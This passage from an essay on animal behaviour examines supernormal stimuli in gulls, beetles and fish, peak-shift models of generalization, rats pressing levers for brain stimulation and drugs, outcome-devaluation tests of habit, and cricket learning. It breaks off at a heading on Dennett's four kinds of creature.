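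The original oystercatcher test used a giant egg, and neither Booy and Tinbergen's article nor Tinbergen's 1948 paper mentions a volleyball. The idea of a bird sitting on a volleyball has some basis, since Tinbergen wrote that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate rounded objects of very different sizes. But a volleyball is about 21 cm across, three times the length of a herring gull's egg, and the largest dummies in the Groningen size series were only twice the egg's length. Those dummies already seemed to frighten some gulls, so a still larger object would not necessarily attract them more.

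There is even less evidence that birds abandon their own clutch for an oversized egg. In a choice test, researchers record which egg a bird fetches or sits on first, but they don't follow the bird for days to see whether it neglects the others. During the tests with wooden eggs at Wassenaar, the gulls had no real eggs to neglect, because Booy and Tinbergen had taken the clutch into the hide and kept it warm in a box of wood shavings. The nearest thing to desertion in the Groningen work was that some gulls stopped incubating when given dummy eggs in the colours they liked least.

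In one experiment, a herring gull left its real eggs uncovered because it recognized its clutch mainly by location. When Tinbergen moved the eggs into a hollow next to the nest, the gull went back to the empty nest and sat there. A giant egg some distance away would have to overcome this attachment to the nest site to lure the gull off its nest, and a test at the nest rim cannot show whether it would.

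### Gull chicks and the red patch

Tinbergen's most famous experiment was on begging in herring gull chicks. Adults have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip, and a hungry chick pecks at the patch until the parent brings up food. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had already shown that the patch draws more pecks. He offered two chicks a stuffed head with the red patch and another with the patch painted over in yellow, and they pecked 66 times at the head with the patch and 26 times at the one without. But this test compared red only with no patch, so it could not show whether red works better than other colours.

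Tinbergen tested several colours, and textbooks usually report that the chicks preferred red. But *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that black ranked first in the results he published in 1948. He later blamed his method, because he had shown the chicks the red-patched model more often than any other, and chicks lose interest in a model they keep seeing. He adjusted the figures instead of repeating the experiment with each model shown equally often.

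In a separate essay the same year, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's account of the experiment changed and found that he eventually stopped mentioning the correction. For example, in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* (1955), an article for Dutch naturalists, Tinbergen refers readers to his 1948 report for the tendency of newly hatched chicks to peck at anything red within reach, without mentioning the black patch.

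The adjustment itself turned out to be sound. In their first experiment, ten Cate and colleagues used replicas of the original models and again showed the red one more often, and red did not come first. In their second, they showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen had never done. Red moved to the top, while the other models kept the same order. The chicks' interest in the red model had also fallen disproportionately when they saw it more often, as Tinbergen's explanation required.

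So the preference for red holds up, and the adjusted figures were not far off, but the direct evidence dates only from 2009. Before then, anyone who cited the red patch as an experimental result was relying on Tinbergen's guess about how much boredom had distorted his data. This is also a reason to be cautious about the oystercatcher experiment, which most people know only from his summary.

Chicks also respond to supernormal stimuli. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a model of a parent's head. They suggested that the rod looks like a parent's bill from the angle at which a crouching chick first sees it. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), Ross-Smith studied the same effect in a related species and found little support for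 this explanation. There was some evidence that the rod instead appeals to a preference for certain kinds of food, because chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped. The chicks quickly changed what they pecked at with experience, so learning can modify this instinct.

The effect does not extend to every gull species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) showed nine laughing gull chicks cardboard heads with different bills, in random order. The chicks pecked 26.8 times a minute at the normal bill, 20.7 times at a very long, thin one and 10 times at a short one. The difference between the normal and long bills was too small to be reliable, but the chicks showed no sign of the herring gull chicks' preference for long bills. Evidently, exaggerating an attractive feature does not always make an object supernormal.

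### Beetles on beer bottles

Oystercatchers encounter giant eggs only when zoologists put them there, but people sometimes make supernormal stimuli by accident. In 1983 the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles by the roadside. Female jewel beetles are large, brown and shiny, with small pits on their wing cases. The bottles were also brown and shiny, but larger, with rows of small bumps on the glass.

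Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, and two of them attracted male beetles within half an hour. The beetles stayed on the bottles until someone pulled them off, and one held on while ants bit at its genitals. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none, so the males were not mounting just any glass.

In some ways this is weaker evidence than the egg tests, because Gwynne and Rentz did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a live female and so could not show that males preferred the bottle. But they did observe real harm to the males. A gull gets its eggs back when the experiment ends, whereas a male beetle on a bottle loses time he could spend finding a mate and may die there. This makes the bottle an evolutionary trap as well as a likely supernormal stimulus.

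### Preference and goals

A gull that fetches the larger of two eggs differs from a moth circling a lamp. The moth has only misjudged which way is up, whereas the gull reaches for one of two objects it can see and works to get it into the nest. The gull also seems to trade size off against colour, as one would expect of an animal with preferences in Spurrett's sense.

This preference is narrow, though. The Groningen group compared it with how herring gulls respond to objects in other situations and found that the favoured combination of features is largely specific to incubation. The separate contributions of an egg's features, added together, are enough to rank eggs consistently, so the choice tests don't show that the gull has "a bigger egg" in mind as a goal.

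The usual evidence that a bird retrieving an egg has no goal in mind comes from the greylag goose, which Tinbergen studied with the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen* describes how a goose that has started rolling an egg keeps drawing its head back even if someone takes the egg away. This suggests that the movement, once started, does not need an egg to continue. The evidence is not decisive, because a person reaching for a cup can also complete the movement after the cup is gone, and the process by which the goose chooses what to fetch may differ from the one that controls the fetching.

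A better test would be to make large eggs worthless to the bird, but none of these experiments tried it. In the closest one, gulls that had to sit on unusual dummy eggs later preferred to fetch dummies of that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference. So gulls can learn which eggs to favour, but here they learned to favour wooden eggs, which never hatch.

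## Why an exaggerated cue can beat the real one

Gulls never lay eggs twice the normal length, so fetching such eggs can't have helped them produce chicks. The preference for them must be a side effect of how gulls respond to the eggs they do encounter. Biologists and psychologists have three main explanations for such side effects: peak shift, open-ended preference and unequal costs. More than one can apply to the same animal, but they lead to different predictions about how far the preference extends and what would change it.

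### Peak shift

Peak shift is best known from pigeons pecking at coloured lights. The psychologist Staddon describes the classic experiment, which Hanson published in 1959. One group of pigeons got food for pecking at a green light of 550 nanometres (nm). When tested with other colours too, they still pecked most at 550 nm. For a second group, the same green light alternated with a yellower one of 570 nm that never brought food. These birds pecked most at about 540 nm. They had never earned food at that colour, but it was further from the unrewarded light than the rewarded green was.

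Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Training leaves the animal with a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and a tendency to hold back, which is strongest at the unrewarded one. Both spread to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped curve, and behaviour follows the difference between them. For example:

response(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

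Here *x* is a position on a scale such as colour, with the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the factor of 0.5 makes the tendency to hold back half as strong as the tendency to respond.

At the rewarded stimulus the response is 1 − 0.5 × 0.607, or about 0.70. The first curve is at its top there, so a small step to the right loses almost nothing. The second curve is falling steeply, so the same step gets rid of some of the holding back, and the difference between the curves keeps rising. It stops rising where the two slopes are equal:

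*x* · exp(−*x*²/2) = 0.5 · (*x* + 1) · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.29, where the response is 0.959 − 0.218, or about 0.74. The animal therefore responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered. The advantage is small and soon disappears, since the response falls to 0.54 at *x* = 1 and 0.13 at *x* = 2.

If the unrewarded stimulus moves out to −3, the two curves barely overlap and the peak shifts by less than 0.02. In Hanson's pigeons, too, the peak moved further when the unrewarded colour was closer to the rewarded one. The weakest response should also shift, in a mirror image of the peak, to a point beyond the unrewarded stimulus. This is hard to see in practice because the formula gives −0.17 at *x* = −2, and a pigeon cannot peck fewer than zero times. In 1965 Guttman got round this by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 different colours, which raised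 their pecking across the whole range, and the mirror image then appeared.

Staddon suggests that pigeons hold back from pecking the unrewarded colour because it comes to prompt other activities, such as pacing or turning, which compete with pecking for time. A simple model of this competition again produces one bell curve minus another. But he also says that peak shift does not appear if the birds spend several days with one colour before they see the other. That makes his account hard to apply to an inherited preference, which doesn't depend on how quickly two stimuli alternate during training.

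### Bumblebees on coloured flowers

A more recent test had mixed results. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) trained 96 bumblebees on artificial flowers in six colours, from green (A) to blue (F). They mainly wanted to know whether an unexpected treat makes bees "optimistic", so they gave half the bees a drop of strong sugar solution just before the test.

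In the first experiment, flowers of colour C held sugar water and flowers of colour F held plain water. Each bee trained until it got eight of its first ten choices right. It then faced 24 flowers, four of each colour and none with sugar, and the researchers counted its first 20 choices. The 16 bees that had no treat visited B, a new colour on the far side of C from F, about as often as they visited C. This is a weak peak shift, because the bees did not prefer B to the rewarded colour.

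In the second experiment the bees never met an unrewarded flower, and the shift disappeared, as Spence's explanation predicts. But these bees had learned so little that F was the only colour they clearly visited less often than C, so the result is weak evidence for his explanation.

The third experiment put the sugar in D, one step closer to the unrewarded F. Judging by Hanson's pigeons, the shift should have been larger, but the bees visited D far more than any other colour and showed no shift. Strang and Muth suggest that the harder task narrowed both curves until they no longer overlapped. The formula allows for this, since making both curves a third as wide has the same effect as moving the unrewarded stimulus out to −3. But if bringing the stimuli closer together can either enlarge the shift or abolish it, the theory predicts little until someone measures the widths separately. Strang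 and Muth had no direct way to measure the curve around the unrewarded colour.

### Ghirlanda and Enquist on generalization

Spence's curves also don't explain why animals' responses to some cues keep rising as the cue becomes more extreme, because the difference between two bell curves always shrinks towards zero far from their peaks. In a 1975 experiment, rats heard noise at 78 and 87 decibels and were rewarded for responding at only one of the two levels. Their responses increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it, whether the rewarded level was the louder or the quieter one.

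Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, get both patterns from one rule. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in a sense organ. To find the overlap between two stimuli, written *a*·*b*, they multiply the two activations of each cell and add up the results. A new stimulus *s* should draw a stronger response the more it overlaps with the positive stimulus *s*₊ and the less it overlaps with the negative one *s*₋:

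*d*(*s*) = *s*·*s*₊ − *s*·*s*₋

The value of *d* ranks stimuli but does not give the strength of the response. Ringed plovers, for example, preferred artificial eggs with black spots on white to their own brown-spotted eggs. A simple model of this preference, with invented numbers, has two cells, one aimed at the background of the egg and the other at a spot. Bare ground activates the cells by 0.5 and 0.5, a normal egg by 0.6 and 0.4, and the artificial egg by 0.9 and 0.1. With the normal egg as the positive stimulus and the ground as the negative one, *d* is 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 for the normal egg and 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 for the artificial one. The artificial egg has the higher *d* because it differs from the ground in the same way as a normal egg, but by a larger amount.

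Ghirlanda and Enquist call this reading of the plover experiment provisional, because the original researchers tried no other artificial eggs. It makes the testable prediction that plovers should prefer a normal egg to a plain egg the colour of the ground, and should prefer either of these to a dark egg with pale spots.

The difference between colour and loudness also follows from the rule. A louder noise activates the responding cells more strongly, so its overlap with a rewarded noise can keep growing. A change of wavelength shifts activation from some cells to others, leaving the total about the same, so the overlap must peak and then fall.

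*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found these two shapes throughout. The strongest response was not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus on scales like colour, but could be considerably stronger on scales of intensity. The results were much the same whether the animals had learned the response or inherited it, and the review found no difference in principle between peak shift and the response to supernormal stimuli.

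Zebra finches show that the same thing can happen outside a training box. Young finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like. Males later prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

### Preferences with no upper limit

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference open-ended if it does not decline anywhere in the range tested. The term describes only the shape of the preference curve. A preference might evolve that shape because selection never penalises a taste for sizes that never occur.

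Suppose no gull's egg is ever longer than 8 cm. One gull follows the rule "the bigger the better", and another follows "the bigger the better up to 8 cm, and after that the smaller the better". The two birds make the same choices in every natural nest, so selection cannot favour either rule. If the simpler rule takes less machinery to build, we should expect to find that one. Its lack of an upper limit will become apparent only when a zoologist offers the gull a wooden egg longer than 8 cm.

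This explains only what happens beyond 8 cm. Among real eggs, there must have been another reason to prefer bigger ones, or a preference for undersized eggs would be just as likely. In mate choice, at least, the two directions are not equally common. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* cites an earlier review of animal calls, which found that females whose preferences depart from the average usually favour more of a feature.

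*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (Bose, Windorfer and colleagues, 2020) tested for open-ended preferences in a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that hides and breeds in empty snail shells. In natural shells, length, width and opening size nearly always increase together, so nobody could tell which of them the fish cared about. The team scanned one shell and 3D-printed copies, changing one feature at a time.

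Eighty fish took part, ten males and ten females for each feature. A fish had 20 hours to choose among seven copies, which ranged from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above. Nearly all the fish made the choice four times. A fish choosing at random would have an average peak preference near zero.

| Feature changed | Average peak preference (standard deviations above the natural mean) |
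|---|---|
| Overall size | 2.6 |
| Length only | 2.1 |
| Width of opening only | 1.4 |

The preference for wide openings was weak, and on two other measures it did not differ from random choice. In overall size, most fish preferred a shell close to the largest on offer. When the team offered a normal shell and its mirror image, which coils in the opposite direction, 28 of the 34 fish that chose took the normal one, so they were not simply drawn to anything unusual.

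However, even the biggest copies were only about as long as the largest natural shells. Natural shells average 43.2 mm, with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so the biggest copies, at three standard deviations above average, were about 60.6 mm long. The longest of the 113 wild shells that the team measured was 60 mm. Bose and colleagues say that a formal test of supernormal stimuli would have to use larger shells. Within the natural range, the preference may be good judgement, because a fish can retreat further from a predator in a longer shell. The experiment shows that the preference increases with shell size, as the evolutionary explanation requires, but leaves open whether it keeps increasing beyond the natural range.

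### Unequal costs

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that selection might push a preference above the average size if choosing something too small does more harm than choosing something too large.

A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an animal judges size imperfectly, so that what it gets differs from what it aims for by a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. If each millimetre too small does three times as much harm as each millimetre too large, the animal does best to aim 0.67σ above the ideal size, so that it ends up with something too small only one time in four. If each millimetre too small does nine times as much harm, the best aim is 1.28σ above the ideal.

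The size of the bias therefore depends on how bad the animal's judgement is. If it never made mistakes, it would have no reason to aim high, just as the perfectly informed agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model had no reason to like food for its own sake. The calculation also produces a fairly modest bias. An animal would prefer an egg twice the normal length only if its judgement were very poor, if one kind of mistake were much worse than the other, or if its preference were also open-ended. An open-ended preference is plausible, because a taste for enormous eggs does no harm if there are none to choose.

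The unequal consequences of different mistakes may also explain why peak shift exists. In *Peak shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution*, Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005) let bumblebees forage among artificial flowers, some rewarding and some unrewarding but similar in colour. When the researchers changed how common the flowers were, how much their colours varied and what a visit was worth, the bees came to prefer new colours that they were less likely to confuse with the unrewarding kind. A bee that can't be sure which kind of flower it is looking at does better to choose a colour further from the unrewarding flowers than the average rewarding flower's colour is. On this view, the bias arises as Spence's two curves describe, and it is useful because it lowers the risk of a mistake.

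### Which explanation fits the eggs

With a learned preference, an experimenter can tell the explanations apart by changing the training. Peak shift should vanish without the unrewarded stimulus and should reverse direction if that stimulus moves to the other side of the rewarded one. If the preference arises because one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, changing the consequences of each mistake should move the preference. Researchers can't change the past selection that produced an inherited preference, so they have to compare species or populations. For instance, cuckoos' hosts raise fewer of their own young when they accept the wrong egg. If open-ended preferences survive only where nothing selects against them, these hosts' preferences should have an upper limit that gulls' preferences lack.

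The evidence is thin for the most famous result, the preference for large eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist give egg examples that concern colour, brightness and contrast rather than size. They interpret some gulls' preference for colours other than that of their own eggs as a peak shift away from the colour of the nest. They also note that herring gulls preferred the lighter of two grey eggs, as one would expect if preference increases with intensity, although the birds did not reliably prefer white.

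Size is harder to explain with Ghirlanda and Enquist's rule. In its simplest version, with bare ground as the negative stimulus, a giant egg draws only as strong a response as a normal one. The extra part of the giant egg's image falls on cells that a normal egg and bare ground activate equally, so its overlaps with those two stimuli cancel there. The rule would need further assumptions about how the brain processes size, and they accept that it already needs similar ones for tilted lines.

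The Groningen gulls' preference for ever larger dummy eggs looks more open-ended, with fear rather than the preference itself setting the limit. Gulls could have evolved to favour larger eggs because errors in the two directions do unequal harm, but showing this would require measuring how much a gull loses by favouring an egg that is too small and how much by favouring one that is too large. Choice tests at the nest rim do not measure either loss.

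### Errors without a goal

All three explanations involve a rule that works for the stimuli an animal or its ancestors encountered but gives odd results for stimuli outside that range, such as a wooden egg or an engineered snack. None of the calculations includes a goal, and an animal could follow any of these rules just by reacting more strongly to some patterns of stimulation than to others.

Animals that do have goals can make the same errors, though. Ghirlanda and Enquist's review covers people as well as insects, so a supernormal response is not evidence either way about whether the animal is pursuing a goal. They give two possible reasons for the similarity between such different species. Nervous systems may share some general properties, or there may be only a few good ways to cope with unfamiliar stimuli, in which case different lineages could have arrived at the same one separately.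 The similarity therefore does not establish the gradualist claim that one mechanism runs through the whole series. Even a shared mechanism would only determine which stimuli an animal treats as alike, and reflexes depend on that as much as desires do.

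## Rats that work for sugar, drugs and brain stimulation

A gull's preference for big eggs can mislead it only if something egg-like turns up near the nest. Learning exposes a rat to a much wider range of mistakes, because the rat becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Laboratory rats quickly learn to press a lever, something no wild rat ever needed to do, for sweetened water, cocaine or a pulse of current in their own brains. Selection shaped what counts as a reward, but animals that learn in this way, which Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures, can find ways to get it that their ancestors never encountered.

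### Pressing a lever for current

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect at McGill University because an electrode missed its target. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds, a psychologist new to surgery, was aiming for a rat's midbrain and hit a spot much further forward. When he switched on the current while the rat was in one corner, it kept going back there. In a 1956 article reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*, he describes steering the animal to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It learned to go halfway down the right arm, where the current came on, and it always stopped there without going on to the food.

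For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner let rats control the current by pressing a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes sessions of three hours with the current on, then half an hour with it off. The score was the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four of the 15 rats had electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain. They scored 75–92% with the current on and 6–21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes in part of the hearing pathway scored zero with the current on and 21–31% with it off, so stimulation there was probably unpleasant.

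This score is a poor measure of speed, since a rat that pressed every 25 seconds would do as well as one that pressed every second. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives actual rates. With no reward, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding current raised the rate to at least 200 an hour. Rates of around 5,000 an hour were common with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, and the highest, from a site in the midbrain, was 7,000, or almost two presses a second.

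To test whether the rats were seeking the current or had developed some kind of compulsion from being shut in a small box with a pedal, Olds made them run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current yet that day, so they must have been using what they had learned on earlier days. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to the next. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

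Rats will press a lever for brain stimulation for many hours, but some kinds of stimulation seem to satisfy them. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the first rat in the lever box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free shock started it pressing again. Another rat, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

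### Wanting and liking

Lever pressing shows that brain stimulation makes an animal press again, but not how the stimulation feels. Psychologists in the 1950s nonetheless took reward to mean pleasure, as Norgren notes, and the public came to associate Olds with the discovery of pleasure in the brain.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they came to separate wanting a reward from liking it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can judge whether a rat likes a taste without making the rat work for it. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant areas still licked their lips normally when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. But they no longer ate, drank or pursued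 any other reward of their own accord. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of liking it. These findings counted against the view, held by most neuroscientists at the time, that dopamine produced pleasure.

Robinson and Berridge call what dopamine contributes "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not be a conscious desire. In one experiment they cite, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. To explain addiction, Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to cues for the drug, so "wanting" can grow while pleasure stays the same or declines.

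Cues for food or drugs can become attractive in themselves. Some rats approach and touch a lever that only signals food, and some drug users search for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. In these cases, learning has added a new proxy to the one that natural selection supplied.

It is unclear how often wanting and liking diverge in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that animals normally want things because they find them rewarding, and that most exceptions involve interference with dopamine, including by addictive drugs. This may well be true of a rat eating its usual food, but stimulating the brain with an electrode is also a form of interference. Dopamine also does not fully explain Olds's results. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) concludes that the reward signal from brain stimulation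 can affect behaviour without passing through dopamine neurons.

### Making the reward worthless

A rat may press a lever because it expects sugar and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, much as a gust of air makes a cockroach run. The outcome-devaluation test, described below in its two-lever form, distinguishes between these possibilities.

1. The rat learns two actions for two foods, such as pressing the left lever for grain pellets and the right lever for sugar water.

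2. Away from the levers, the researchers make one of the foods unattractive. They either let the rat eat as much of it as it wants, or follow the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick.

3. The rat goes back to the levers, but neither of them now delivers anything.

4. The researchers count the presses on each lever.

A rat that presses less for the food it associates with sickness must be combining two things it learned separately: which lever produces which food, and what that food is now worth. The levers deliver no food during the test because a rat that received that food for pressing would soon learn to stop, even if it had not been pressing with the food in mind. The second food rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation, since that would reduce pressing on both levers.

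*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* (2022) describes a typical procedure. Rats were given either 25 g of pellets or 100 ml of sugar solution for an hour, then tested for ten minutes. On another day, the procedure was repeated with the other food. If *V* is the number of presses for the food that kept its value and *D* is the number for the food that lost value, the score is (*V* − *D*)/(*V* + *D*). A rat that presses 30 times for the first and 10 times for the second scores 0.5, and a rat that ignores the change in value scores about zero.

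Dickinson and his fellow psychologist Christopher Adams published the classic result in 1981. Rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Those that learned to associate the earned pellets with sickness later pressed less than those that learned to associate the free pellets with sickness. Adams then varied the amount of training. As Smith and Graybiel (2014) explain in *Investigating habits*, rats that had not trained far beyond the point of learning the task pressed less when the food lost its value. Rats with five times as many rewarded presses did not cut back. Their pressing had become a habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the result.

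A rat that passes this test is acting to get the food, which is more than the egg-choice tests showed about gulls. But the rat can pass without knowing why food matters. It could pass just as well with saccharin, which contains no energy, as with sugar.

### How habits form

In later experiments, long training did not always produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training, including a classic study with two actions and two foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had drunk some beforehand, although individuals varied.

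Habits can also form quickly. The 13 rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) worked in a box where the lever slid out at the start of each trial. After one session they still responded to a change in the food's value, but by the sixth session they no longer did. A clear signal to act may therefore matter more for forming a habit than the number of repetitions.

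*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017) tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, and tested the last group again after 15 more days. The rats pressed less for devalued food only in the middle of training. Perhaps rats first learn that pressing is worthwhile and only later learn what it produces. If so, insensitivity to the food's value can come before goal-directed action as well as after it.

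The same rat can pass a test of goal-directedness with one behaviour and fail it with another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats kept pressing the lever after their food had been paired with sickness, but they visited the food tray less often. In such cases, asking whether the rat is goal-directed is too crude, which is another reason to classify behaviours rather than species.

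Recent work has mainly made researchers more careful about what counts as a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that in experiments on people, an attempt to make a reward worthless may not fully succeed. Someone who still wants the reward a little has reason to keep working for it, and a researcher may mistake this for habit. The finding that animals start out goal-directed is less vulnerable to this problem. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a similar amount of another flavour.

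Another objection, from Robinson and Berridge, is that an animal may continue after devaluation because something still makes it "want" the reward intensely, rather than out of habit. They point out that people with addictions find money, locate sellers and negotiate deals, often solving a new problem each day, which they could not do by fixed habit. Failing the devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence about what drives an animal than passing it.

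### When rats choose something else

In most drug experiments, the rat can only take the drug or do nothing, which makes it hard to know how strong the attraction is. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* (2019) describes an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues in which rats could choose between saccharin-sweetened water and intravenous cocaine. After trying both several times, 94% preferred the sweet water. The cocaine was still rewarding, since the rats pressed for it as often as they could when it was available. Saccharin is itself a proxy for food, sweet but without calories, so the result does not show rats returning to what is good for them.

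Rats can also prefer company to drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to work for drugs and for contact with another rat, then made them choose. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute where the team worked, reports that the rats gave up both heroin and methamphetamine to spend time with another rat.

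Venniro and colleagues found that rats preferred company to drugs regardless of how they were housed, which drug they had taken, how large the dose was or how addicted they appeared. Housing matters because laboratory rats often live alone, which could make company unusually attractive. It also affects drug use. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* (2021) reports that isolation and other social stresses generally lead animals to take more drugs, and *Friend of the Devil* (2022) cites experiments in which rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any. Venniro told Addiction Professional that the team's method is quite different from the "rat park" experiments, in which rats lived together in a large enclosure. In the newer experiments, each rat had to choose between the drug and company.

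The terms of the choice mattered more than the rats' housing. Rats were more likely to choose the drug if the company of another rat came after a delay or with punishment. These experiments therefore show that a drug's appeal depends on what else is available and how soon, not that drugs are weak rewards. This may partly explain why people with addictions so often choose drugs over a job or a repaired friendship, whose benefits can take months to arrive.

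*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for competition between cocaine seeking and social contact in the brains of male rats. The rats had learned to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, then spent weeks without it. Half an hour with two young rats reduced their attempts to get the drug again, while half an hour with toy rats or anaesthetised ones made no difference. Of the 380 dopamine neurons the team followed, 22% responded only to cocaine seeking, 17% only to social contact and 9% to both.

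Zheng and colleagues interpret these as two distinct groups of cells that inhibit each other. The overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because 34 of the 380 neurons responded to both rewards and about 31 would have done so by chance if the two responses were unrelated. But cells that responded strongly to one reward tended to respond weakly to the other, and more than half of the cells that responded to a reward did so again on another day. So even within one rat, working for different rewards involves more than an increase in a single dopamine signal.

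### Learning in insects and other simple animals

Crickets pass a version of the devaluation test, which is evidence against the idea that goal-directed behaviour began with mammals. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) describes experiments on crickets that had gone three days without water. Each cricket smelled an odour and then received a drop of water, four times in one day. The next day it drank until it stopped on its own, and the researchers then measured how long it explored that odour and a different one. Crickets that were no longer thirsty showed no preference for the odour that had signalled water. Control experiments ruled out the possibility that crickets that had drunk their fill lacked the ability or motivation to explore.

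Crickets that had four pairings a day for three days still preferred the odour after drinking their fill of water. The spacing mattered, because crickets that had all 12 pairings in one day remained at least partly sensitive to the water's value. So crickets, too, can move from a flexible response to something like a habit.

Mizunami explains the change with two pathways in the cricket's brain. One runs directly from the odour to the response, and the other runs through neurons that represent the value of water and use octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline. Early in training the cricket responds only if both pathways are active, but with enough training the direct one is enough. If so, a drug that blocks octopamine should abolish the response after short training but have no effect after long training, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

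Unlike the rats, the cricket received water whatever it did, so it learned what the odour signalled, not what its own action would produce. This is evidence of expectation, but not of goal-directed action. Insects can also learn from the results of their own behaviour. In *Shaping of olfactory responses by taste in a new assay* (2025), fruit flies that could give themselves the smell of cider vinegar did so increasingly often during the session. But a growing habit would produce the same increase, so this does not show that the flies were pursuing the smell as a goal.

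Simpler animals give less support for a smooth series. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill more strongly at a light touch after that touch has been paired with a strong stimulus to the tail. The learning strengthens a direct connection from touch to movement, and there is no sign that the slug represents what is coming. Flatworms can learn that two events go together, but nobody yet knows whether they respond to the current value of what they expect. Mizunami guesses that they do not, because they lack the elaborate brain centres that insects have.

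Behaviour appears to change gradually because it is a changing mixture of two kinds of response, one that depends on the value of the result and one that does not. In crickets, training gradually shifts control from one pathway to the other, and in rats both kinds of control are usually present at once. This gives little support to the idea that a reflex only had to grow to become a pursuit. The chemistry also differs, as crickets appear to signal reward with octopamine, while fruit flies and mammals use dopamine. Similar learning could still have come from a common ancestor or evolved more than once. Testing flatworms with a devalued reward would help to decide between these histories, and giving insects two actions for two foods would show whether they, like rats, can act for a particular result.

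## Dennett's four kinds of creature, and chimpanzees choosing candy

A rat that has been made sick by a food may press a lever for it less often, even though pressing the lever never made it sick. Trial and error alone can't produce this behavior, because the rat hasn't tried pressing and had a bad result. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett tried to describe what else is needed by ranking creatures into four kinds, a scheme he revised in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He called it the Tower of Generate-and-Test because the creatures on every floor improve roughly as species do under natural selection, by producing variations and keeping the ones that work, though the floors differ in where the testing happens.

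### The four floors

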